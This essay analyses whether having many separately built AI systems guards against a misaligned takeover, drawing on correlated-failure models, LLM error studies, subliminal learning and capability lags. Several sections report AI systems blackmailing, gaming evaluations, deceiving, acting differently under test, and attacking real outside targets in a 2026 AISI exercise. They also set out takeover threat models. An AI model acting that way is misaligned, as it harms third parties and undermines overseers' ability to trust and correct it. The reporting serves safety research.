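In the majority case, even a little sharing raises the risk substantially. With c = 0.1, the risk for nine systems is nearly 0.04, about double the figure for independent failures. Adding systems can't remove this extra risk, because the independent part shrinks towards zero as n grows but the c × p part stays the same. With c = 0.5, even a million separately owned systems would leave a majority risk of 0.10. Once there are a handful of systems, making them less alike reduces the risk more than adding another.

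### If competition makes each system worse

The figures so far hold p fixed, although Alexander and Bostrom both feared that close competition would make developers less careful. Suppose racing raises p from 0.2 to 0.3. The majority risk for nine independent systems then rises from 0.02 to 0.10, which is still half the 0.2 risk from one carefully built system. The majority risk would reach 0.2 only if racing pushed p to about 0.37.

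If failures are partly shared, p can rise much less before diffusion stops reducing risk. With c = 0.5, a rise in p from 0.2 to 0.3 brings the majority risk for nine systems to 0.20, the same as for a single system with p = 0.2, so diffusion has no benefit even in the case that favours it. In the one-is-enough case with independent failures, the same rise in p increases the risk from 0.87 to 0.96.

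Condorcet's result reverses when p is above 0.5, so adding independent systems makes a misaligned majority more likely. At p = 0.6, the risk is 0.60 with a single system and 0.73 with a majority vote of nine independent systems. Anyone who thinks a typical advanced system will probably be misaligned should therefore not expect more systems to reduce the risk, whether their failures are independent or shared.

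### The effective number of systems

It is tempting to ask how many independent systems a set of partly similar ones is worth. Kohli borrows a formula for this from the statistics of surveys. If r is the average correlation between the failures of two systems, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

A correlation of r = 0 means that two systems' failures are unrelated, and r = 1 means that they always fail together. In the model above, r happens to equal c. Nine systems with r = 0.5 are worth 9/5, or 1.8, independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that this effective number cannot exceed 1/r when r is positive, so at r = 0.5 no collection of systems is worth more than two independent ones.

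The formula is only a rough summary of diversity, and groups of systems with the same effective number can have quite different risks. It assumes that every pair is about equally correlated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also notes that it describes what happens when one averages errors, and catastrophes don't depend on an average error. Suppose the nine systems belong to three lineages of three, and that the members of a lineage always fail together while the lineages fail independently. The average correlation is 0.25 and the effective number is three, the same as for nine systems with a common cause of c = 0.25. But with p = 0.2, the one-is-enough risk is 0.49 for the three lineages and 0.70 for the common cause, while the majority risks are 0.10 and 0.06 respectively.

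Extra systems can still help when the effective number of independent votes is low. Kohli found that a panel of nine AI models used as judges was worth about 2.2 independent votes and did no better, or barely better, than its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 AI judges was worth only about 2.6 votes but outperformed each of its members.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

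Software engineers debated shared failures long before anyone raised the issue for AI. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. This is a small-scale example of the majority case. Advocates of the method hoped it would be very reliable because they assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

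In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students wrote 27 versions of a program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and agreed not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, which meant checking fifteen conditions, many of them geometrical. Each also had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same fault from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

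The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of the inputs. However, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. About 127 such inputs would be expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the calculation. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

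The students had apparently not copied from each other. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the shared faults involved programs from both universities. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people make mistakes in the same places.

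When some inputs are harder than others, programs can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if neither programmer influenced the other. Suppose half of all inputs are easy and no program fails on them, while each program fails on 40% of the hard ones. Each program then fails on 20% of inputs overall. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 4% of inputs, but they both fail on 8%. Two AI laboratories that share no code, data or staff could be in the same position if some part of alignment is hard for every known method.

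Even so, redundancy helped a good deal. Knight and Leveson's later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three that vote, about 17 times lower. The failure counts in the original paper imply that such a group would have failed on about one input in a million (0.000001) if its programs had failed independently. Shared failures therefore removed most of the gain that theory predicted.

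### The dispute over the experiment

The experiment's main critic was Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, presents the method as a disciplined process, with rules that keep the teams apart, a communication protocol and explicit requirements for diversity. In papers that Knight and Leveson quote at length, he and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, complained that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" and classroom programmers. They said the task was too small to allow much diversity and the testing was inadequate. They also said their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, had given different results, with very few identical faults.

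Knight and Leveson answered that the Los Angeles group had never tested for independence. The group had counted identical faults in the code, but voting fails when programs go wrong on the same input, which can happen even when their faults differ. They also thought that the group's 64-page specification had reduced diversity by prescribing algorithms, whereas their own short one covered only what the program must do. As for casual programming, they pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in any of the group's experiments with published failure rates.

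Their best evidence came from a NASA study led by David Eckhardt, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs. According to Knight and Leveson, it used methods close to those of the Los Angeles group, and Kelly took part, yet its researchers also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. Here too, voting cut the average failure rate, from 0.006 to 0.0002.

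The critics seem to have lost on the narrow question of independence. They offered no statistical test that supported it, and a team that included one of them found against it. But they may well have been right that a better process would produce fewer shared faults, a claim that neither side had tested in a controlled experiment. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to this one program from the beginning and said that N-version programming might still be useful. Years later, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still described fault correlation as "a debatable topic".

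In June 2026, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It used the original specification and admitted 48 programs, written in three programming languages by agents running on models from several companies. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. One geometrical mistake caused most of these failures. Grouping the programs in threes and taking a majority vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. But voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. On a broader set of 224 problems, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira,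 Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting achieved less than half of the gain expected if failures were independent.

These experiments are only an analogy for misalignment. A program that miscalculates an angle has no aims and doesn't hide its mistake from testers. But the experiments do count against the assumption that people working separately make independent mistakes. The correlation between catastrophic AI failures is much harder to measure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't establish independence even for ordinary software if it has to be extremely reliable, and that the arguments for assuming it are too weak. Knight and Leveson could run their programs a million times, but nobody can do the same with the circumstances in which an advanced AI system might try to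 take power, so any value of c for such failures will rest partly on judgement.

### What the model leaves out

The nine systems in the model are equally powerful, unlike real ones. If one system holds more than half of AI resources, the majority risk is just that system's own risk, 0.20. A smaller lead also raises the risk. If one system holds 40% of resources and the other eight share the rest equally, with p = 0.2 and independent failures, the chance that misaligned systems hold a majority is about 0.10, five times the figure for equal systems. Counting developers can therefore overstate the protection.

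The model also ignores timing. Misaligned systems that reveal themselves one at a time are easier to deal with than five that act in the same week, since developers can repair or shut down each one before the next appears. But developers keep replacing their models, and each generation brings a new chance of failure. If ten generations were independent of one another, a majority risk of 0.02 per generation would accumulate to about 0.18. The equivalent risk for a single system replaced ten times would be 0.89, so diffusion keeps its relative advantage, but the absolute risk no longer looks small.

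Adding up the resources of all misaligned systems assumes that they work together, and counting the sound ones as protection assumes that they resist. Either assumption could be wrong. The first is probably too pessimistic when failures are independent, because systems that went wrong for different reasons may have different goals and get in each other's way. Systems with a shared fault are more likely to have the same goal. The common-cause figures may therefore understate how much worse shared failures are than independent ones in the majority case.

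Perhaps the most serious omission is that p does not depend on n. The racing example assumed a higher p, but the model does not include any rule for how much p would rise with each new competitor, or whether it would rise at all. More developers might mean more alignment research and more outside scrutiny, which would lower p. The literature on guards suggests less obvious ways for p to rise. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system and found support for two of the three hypotheses he took from Sagan. The three were common-mode error; social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to cover for them; and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. An AI developer that believed everyone else's systems would keep a misaligned one in check might do both of the latter, and test its own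 system a little less carefully before release.

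## Evidence on whether different models fail alike

The probability model needs an estimate of how far different AI models share failures, which nobody has measured for catastrophic misalignment. Researchers have instead measured things that are easier to observe, such as how often models from different companies give the same wrong answer. The same fault could end up in several companies' models in at least five ways. One is through reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for good outcomes.

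| Route to a shared fault | How it works | Does it cross company lines? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping training data | Models learn the same errors and habits from the same text | Yes, routinely, because developers all collect text from the public web |
| Distillation | A model picks up traits of the model whose outputs it trains on | Yes, whenever a company trains on a rival's outputs, with or without permission |
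| Common base models | Every descendant starts from the same parameters | Yes for published weights, rarely for closed ones |
| Similar reinforcement learning | Developers reward the same outcomes, such as passing a program's tests, and so encourage the same shortcuts | Yes, even without any exchange of data or weights |
| Shared tools and evaluators | One benchmark, AI grader or outside tester misses the same fault in several models | Yes, where companies use the same ones |

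Shared evaluators can also mislead researchers. A badly built test may cause sound models to misbehave, making them appear to share a fault.

### The same wrong answers

The broadest measurement is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which covers 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on average on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm. Random picking would produce agreement of about 13% and 33%, respectively.

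Most of this agreement is between models from different companies. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer was associated with only about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with about 8. More accurate models also agreed more. On Helm, the regression implies that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average will agree on about 74% of their joint errors. One pair, from Google and the firm Writer, agreed on 99.87% of theirs, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A match that close suggests an undisclosed common ancestor, so the number of companies may be a poor measure of the number of separate model lineages.

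Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Independent models score 0 and models that always agree score 1. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate groups were also more alike. Harder questions explained little of this, and the trend was stronger among models that developers had tuned to follow instructions. In a separate experiment, nine models judged other models' written answers and gave higher marks to those that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. So a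 company that hires a rival's model to audit its own gets a less independent auditor than it might think.

Several studies from 2026 suggest that different models tend to make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and finds an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for the effective number of systems, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, whereas three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and finds an error correlation of 0.59 between different models, with no distinguishably greater similarity within model families. On legal questions in *Do Large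 Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on these questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer.

Most of these figures compare models in pairs, which may not show how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models each fail on half of all problems, and the problems come in four equally common kinds. In one case, all three models fail on the first kind, and a different model fails alone on each of the other three. In another case, no model fails on the first kind, and a different pair fails on each of the other three. In both cases, any two models fail together on a quarter of problems, as they would if their failures were independent. But all three fail together on a quarter of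 problems in the first case and never in the second.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and then measures it. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed on the same 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. The excess rests on 17 problems, and a wrong answer key or a grader that misread correct answers would produce the same pattern. If the excess is real, estimates based only on pairs of models understate how often all the models fail together, at least for large groups.

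Similarity is harder to judge when a question has no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 responses to each, and scored how close in meaning the responses were. Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs. DeepSeek-V3 was about as close to OpenAI's GPT-4o as to Alibaba's Qwen. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources or contamination by AI-written text as possible causes, but could not check because companies keep their training details private.

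The random pairs answered different requests, so they were bound to look dissimilar. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas. These had a typical similarity of about 0.7. The original pairs still passed a threshold of 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remained. In the researchers' own sample of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river. The researchers leave open whether the hivemind exists, partly because nobody has collected human answers for comparison.

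Some measurements do show independence. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covers 62 tasks, reports that the deviations of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, correlated at only 0.12, while the eight other models correlated with one another at 0.90. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable models are always more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* gives an error correlation of 0.42 for frontier judges from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's own Gemini judges, but only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges. The 0.07 correlation favours diffusion, since open-weight models seem to add something the frontier models lack, but it may not stay that low. The open-weight judges were less accurate, and a weaker model will make many mistakes that a stronger one avoids. If open models catch up, their remaining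 errors could become more like those of other models.

### Traits that pass from model to model

Distillation might transmit aims as well as mistakes. In experiments on *subliminal learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and then have it write sequences of numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student often names the owl as its favourite animal, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned owls. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the original explanation that, if student and teacher start from the same parameters, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves its parameters in a direction aligned with the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models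 with different starting points, which suggested that hidden traits spread only within a model lineage.

Later work mostly supports this for traits carried by numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the open models OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Tang and colleagues found some transfer across lineages, using small models whose starting parameters, training data and architecture they could vary separately. They counted a preference for an animal as transferred if it was stronger in the student than in every student in a comparison group. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students met this criterion, and their probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35 percentage points. When both starting parameters and the order of the training data differed, 19% met it, with a median rise of 0.8 points, though one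 student gained 61.

Preferences passed more easily between models of different lineages when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word instead of its finished text. With this method, they passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This may be partly because the probabilities include the preferred animal's name. In one test between models of different sizes, almost nothing passed once the researchers excluded animal names. The result is still relevant to open weights, because anyone who holds a model's weights can read its full probabilities, whereas a hosted service usually returns little more than text.

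The spread of hidden traits also depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student that could adjust all its parameters named the cat 3% of the time, while one restricted to a tiny set of added parameters named it 87% of the time. People who customise downloaded models often use restricted methods like this, which take less compute. A hidden trait could therefore spread through an open lineage more readily than experiments with full fine-tuning suggest.

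Models also respond differently to the same procedure, which is evidence for independence. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that it had essentially no effect on Mistral's Ministral and a much larger effect on Qwen than on Google's Gemma. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found no effect on Meta's Llama 3.1. It also found that the trait could depend on context. One Qwen student named the wolf 50% of the time when the opening instruction from its training was present and 13% when it was absent. Feng and colleagues reject the paper's broader claim that the whole effect is an artefact of one fine-tuning method. The null results for Ministral and Llama may partly reflect the settings rather than the models, because the settings matter so much. But the variation suggests that one training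 recipe need not produce the same fault in everyone's models.

### Misbehaviour under the same conditions

In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study published by Anthropic, Lynch and colleagues tested for misalignment directly. They gave models considerable autonomy and put obstacles in the way of their goals, so that the models had a reason to misbehave. As reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), the study found "at least some willingness" to do harm, including blackmail and corporate espionage, in systems from every major provider tested. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

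This shows that no major developer had reliably trained the behaviour away. It is weaker evidence that the models share an aim, because the pressure to act this way came from the scenarios. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which builds on the same work, confirms that goal conflicts and threats to the model increase unsanctioned behaviour. The phrase "some willingness" also covers any frequency of the behaviour, from rare to habitual.

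In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested 11 open-weight models on the same 1,052 scenarios, which offered chances to deceive, cheat on tests or subvert controls. An AI judge scored each model's answer and written reasoning. The rate of risky behaviour varied widely, with Z.ai's GLM-5 showing it in 14% of scenarios and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in 73%. The models also had different weaknesses. Qwen3-235B gamed evaluations in 78% of the relevant scenarios and GLM-5 in 13%, while GLM-4.7 was the most prone to slanting information to steer human decisions, at 85%. If these differences reflect what the models value, they are some of the better evidence that developers produce models with different characters.

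Models from the same company could differ almost as much. GLM-4.7 had an overall rate of 71%, five times that of its successor, and Qwen3.5-397B's rate was less than half of Qwen3-235B's. Kumarage and colleagues say their results could mean either that developers can fix much of this in one generation or that the newer models are better at recognising a test. In the second case, the newer models may share a fault that makes them look less alike, which is that they behave better when they suspect someone is watching. The judge was a DeepSeek model, and Goel and colleagues' finding about lenient judges gives some reason to expect that it went easier on models like itself.

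### The test breaches of 2026

The models that attacked real outside systems in the summer of 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. So many incidents in one season look like a shared failure, which similar training could explain, since developers all reward agents for persisting until they finish a task. But developers were also giving capable agents similar assignments. An agent told to break into a practice target, with a live internet connection and loose boundaries, can end up in somebody else's system without any hostile aim.

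The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) unintentionally came close to separating these explanations. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models from several developers. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the agents worked in simulated company networks but had access to the live internet, and that AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none.

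If the set-up alone had caused the misbehavior, all seven models should have been about equally prone to it. The difference therefore suggests that something about Mythos 5 played a part, and it is evidence against the view that frontier models all have the same disposition. But the figures are counts, not rates, and a model with more runs has more chances to misbehave. The 19 actions were also not independent. One agent left account credentials in public, and agents in later runs found and used them, so a single lapse could lead to several others.

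The two companies' models also shared a technique, though one that any skilled hacker might choose. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exposed its attack tools through public tunnelling services, which make a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. Four separate Mythos 5 runs did the same. Mythos 5 went much further in its worst run, where it invented people to vouch for malicious code and pressed a real developer to accept it. In its written reasoning, it noted that the GitHub site it was using was probably real, but it apparently concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. If so, it acted partly on a mistake about where the test ended, and the same ambiguity could mislead another company's model whatever its aims.

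AISI is itself a shared evaluator, since it tests several companies' models in the same environments. A leak in one environment can produce incidents at two companies in one week, and closing it would prevent both. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagree over whether newer models behaved better because they were better trained or because they knew they were being tested. The set-up therefore partly explains the incidents, because it let the agents reach real targets, and training probably explains much of the difference in how often they did.

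### From shared mistakes to shared aims

Correlated answers to test questions are weak evidence about correlated aims. Some of the correlation may come from the questions themselves. If an answer key is wrong, every strong model will give the right answer and be marked as making the same error. As models improve, such questions account for a larger share of their remaining "errors", which might explain some of the trend that Kim, Goel and their colleagues found. Tempting wrong options also lead models to make the same errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for both effects by using other models to estimate how often wrong answers coincide on each question. This identifies pairs of models that are unusually alike, but it also removes whatever all models have in common, which matters most for the balance-of-power argument.

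Even a perfect measure of shared mistakes would cover only knowledge and reasoning, which can vary independently of aims. In Tang and colleagues' OLMo experiments, training on numbers shifted a model's preferences but barely affected its general command of language. Two models could therefore have the same knowledge but different aims, or make quite different mistakes while both learning to cheat when nobody checks. Correlated errors do show that common data and methods affect rival companies' models in similar ways. Those data and methods could also spread a fault in aims, so the finding should raise estimates of shared failure somewhat, but it is not enough to determine the value of c.

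A better measurement would record the scenarios in which each model misbehaves, since overall rates do not show how much those scenarios overlap. In Kumarage and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking both had a misbehaviour rate of 46.77%. If their failures were independent, both would misbehave in about 22% of scenarios, but the same rates are consistent with any overlap from zero to nearly 47%.

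Researchers would need to run each model many times on each scenario, to tell a stable disposition from chance, and to disguise the tests well enough that models don't behave well just because they recognise a test. Following Chen, they should count how often all of the models fail together and how often most do, weighting each model in the second count by the computing power it runs on. Comparing models that have one thing in common, such as training data but not a base model, would help show which shared feature leads to shared failures. Researchers would also have to find out what the misbehaving models were trying to achieve, because models that each cheat to raise their own score add to the number of failures but would have little reason to cooperate.

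## Whether one system can pull far ahead of the others

Having a variety of AI systems gives little protection if one of them gets far ahead of the rest. The first premise of the balance-of-power argument is that this won't happen. Whether that premise holds depends on how long rivals take to catch up and how much the leader can improve in the meantime.

### Decisive advantage and the speed of takeoff

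In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. He thought the chance of one project getting such a lead depended largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it. If this transition takes days or weeks, the leader will probably complete it before the next project begins it. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it takes months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

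The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that AI takeoff would probably be gradual. He expected that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build slightly worse ones, and that these will already have changed the world. He defined takeoff as gradual if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the rate of recent decades.

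The same lead in time creates a larger gap in strength when AI improves faster. Suppose the strength of AI systems can be measured on a single scale and a rival is four months behind the leader. If strength doubles every four months, the leader is twice as strong as the rival. If it doubles every two weeks, the leader is about 400 times as strong.

This is why LeCun's case for open models depends on rejecting a sudden jump. His "smarter, good AIs" can take down a bad one only if the bad one is not already far ahead, or if people have time to build something better. In the post that Wright quotes, LeCun ridiculed the version that is easiest to reject, in which disaster follows within a minute. A balance could also fail over several months, if the leader improved enormously in the time its rivals took to catch up, so a reader could agree with LeCun about the one-minute scenario and still doubt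 the first premise.

### How far behind the rivals are

In the spring of 2026 no closed developer had a large public lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmark tests into a capabilities index. In the data it published in May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order is unclear. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6.

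The *capability lag* is the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates this lag for general ability, as does Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates it only for hacking, as does Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Estimate | What it compares | Capability lag |
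|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability, daily average | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on long attacks |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |

Epoch AI's four-month estimate comes from a lenient test. For each day in the period, its researchers took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They resampled the benchmark scores to allow for uncertainty, and counted an open model as having plausibly caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When they required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between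 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Epoch AI gives two reasons the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models.

AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on full attacks against simulated company networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed. But AISI draws no conclusions about other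 abilities and doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking at release but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

The figures since October do not show whether the gap is closing. Barry puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. This is at the long end of AISI's range, but Barry and AISI used different tests, so the lag may not have grown. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

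Raschka's figures look better for open models. He measures a model's lag by counting back from the day its weights came out to the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. It was still the best open model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases lagged by 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so they do not show steady narrowing. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark, but a model can win on one benchmark and still trail across many.

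### A lag that cuts two ways

Alexander hopes that aligned closed systems could use their lead over open systems to warn people about dangerous ones. In his Astral Codex Ten post, he expects that lead to stay at about six months. The 2026 measurements suggest a lead of roughly six months or somewhat less. AISI describes this lead as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare.

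The warning would mostly be about capability. A developer whose closed model learns to break into banks can warn everyone that open models will probably be able to do the same within months. The developer can't predict from this whether any particular open model will be misaligned, because that depends on how someone else trains it. The argument also assumes that the closed systems are aligned.

If the leading closed system is the misaligned one, the same lag of months puts everyone else at a disadvantage. Open models can't balance a system that is well ahead of them, and more downloads don't make any copy smarter. The owners of open models could together run far more copies than the leader, which might make up part of the difference, but AISI's results give some reason to doubt that this would be enough. On the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, after which spending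 more on the run didn't get it much further. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. Many copies working together might do better than one, but they would all have the same weakness.

Other closed laboratories are better placed than users of open-weight models to resist a misaligned leading system, at least while the laboratories' models are as close in capability as they were in the spring of 2026. Open weights add fairly little to that resistance.

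### Cheaper training and the leader's advantage

The lag need not disappear as training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why. It writes a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money a developer spends on computing power for training, and f combines how much computing a dollar buys with how well the training method uses it. Better chips and methods raise f, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders' models improve too.

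Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then the largest developers had moved on to systems such as GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Capabilities spread as they get cheaper, but new ones, including dangerous ones, tend to appear first at the developers that spend the most. The gap narrows if performance reaches a ceiling. But even a small lead may bring disproportionately large rewards where models compete directly, and Pilz and colleagues give trading and law as examples. The outcome of a legal case may depend on who has the slightly better AI lawyer, even if everyone has a superintelligent one, as in Zuckerberg's thought experiment.

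In the basic version of the model, f is the same for everyone. But a developer that keeps its improvements secret gets the performance effect without the access effect, because its own models improve while its rivals' costs stay the same.

### Zuckerberg's dilemma

Self-improving AI could produce private gains of this kind on a much larger scale. Zuckerberg raises the problem himself in the essay Meta published in August 2026. In *recursive self-improvement*, an AI system designs better AI, which designs better AI in turn. Once this works, he writes, any laboratory that doesn't devote substantial computing capacity to it will fall behind. But a system that improved its own efficiency could in theory "squeeze 100x or more intelligence out of each gigawatt". It might then outweigh everyone else combined with only a fraction of the world's computing power.

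Suppose one system becomes 100 times as efficient at using computing power while everyone else's efficiency stays the same. If it has a share s of the world's computing power, it outweighs all the others combined when 100 × s is greater than 1 − s, which is true once s exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. With a tenfold gain, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%.

Zuckerberg says the simplest way to keep a balance would be for several laboratories to achieve self-improvement at around the same time. The faster the gains come, the closer together the laboratories must be. Elsewhere in the essay, he calls even a two-month advantage in AI "incredibly valuable". If efficiency rises a hundredfold at a steady rate over a year, a laboratory that starts two months late and improves at the same rate trails by a factor of 100^(2/12), or about 2.2. A few such laboratories could together still outweigh the leader.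 If the whole gain takes two months, the leader is already 100 times as efficient on the day its rival begins. Near-simultaneous self-improvement therefore keeps a balance in a fairly gradual takeoff but not in a fast one. Zuckerberg doesn't rely much on this approach anyway, because he sees no clear reason to expect any of the resulting superintelligences to be benevolent.

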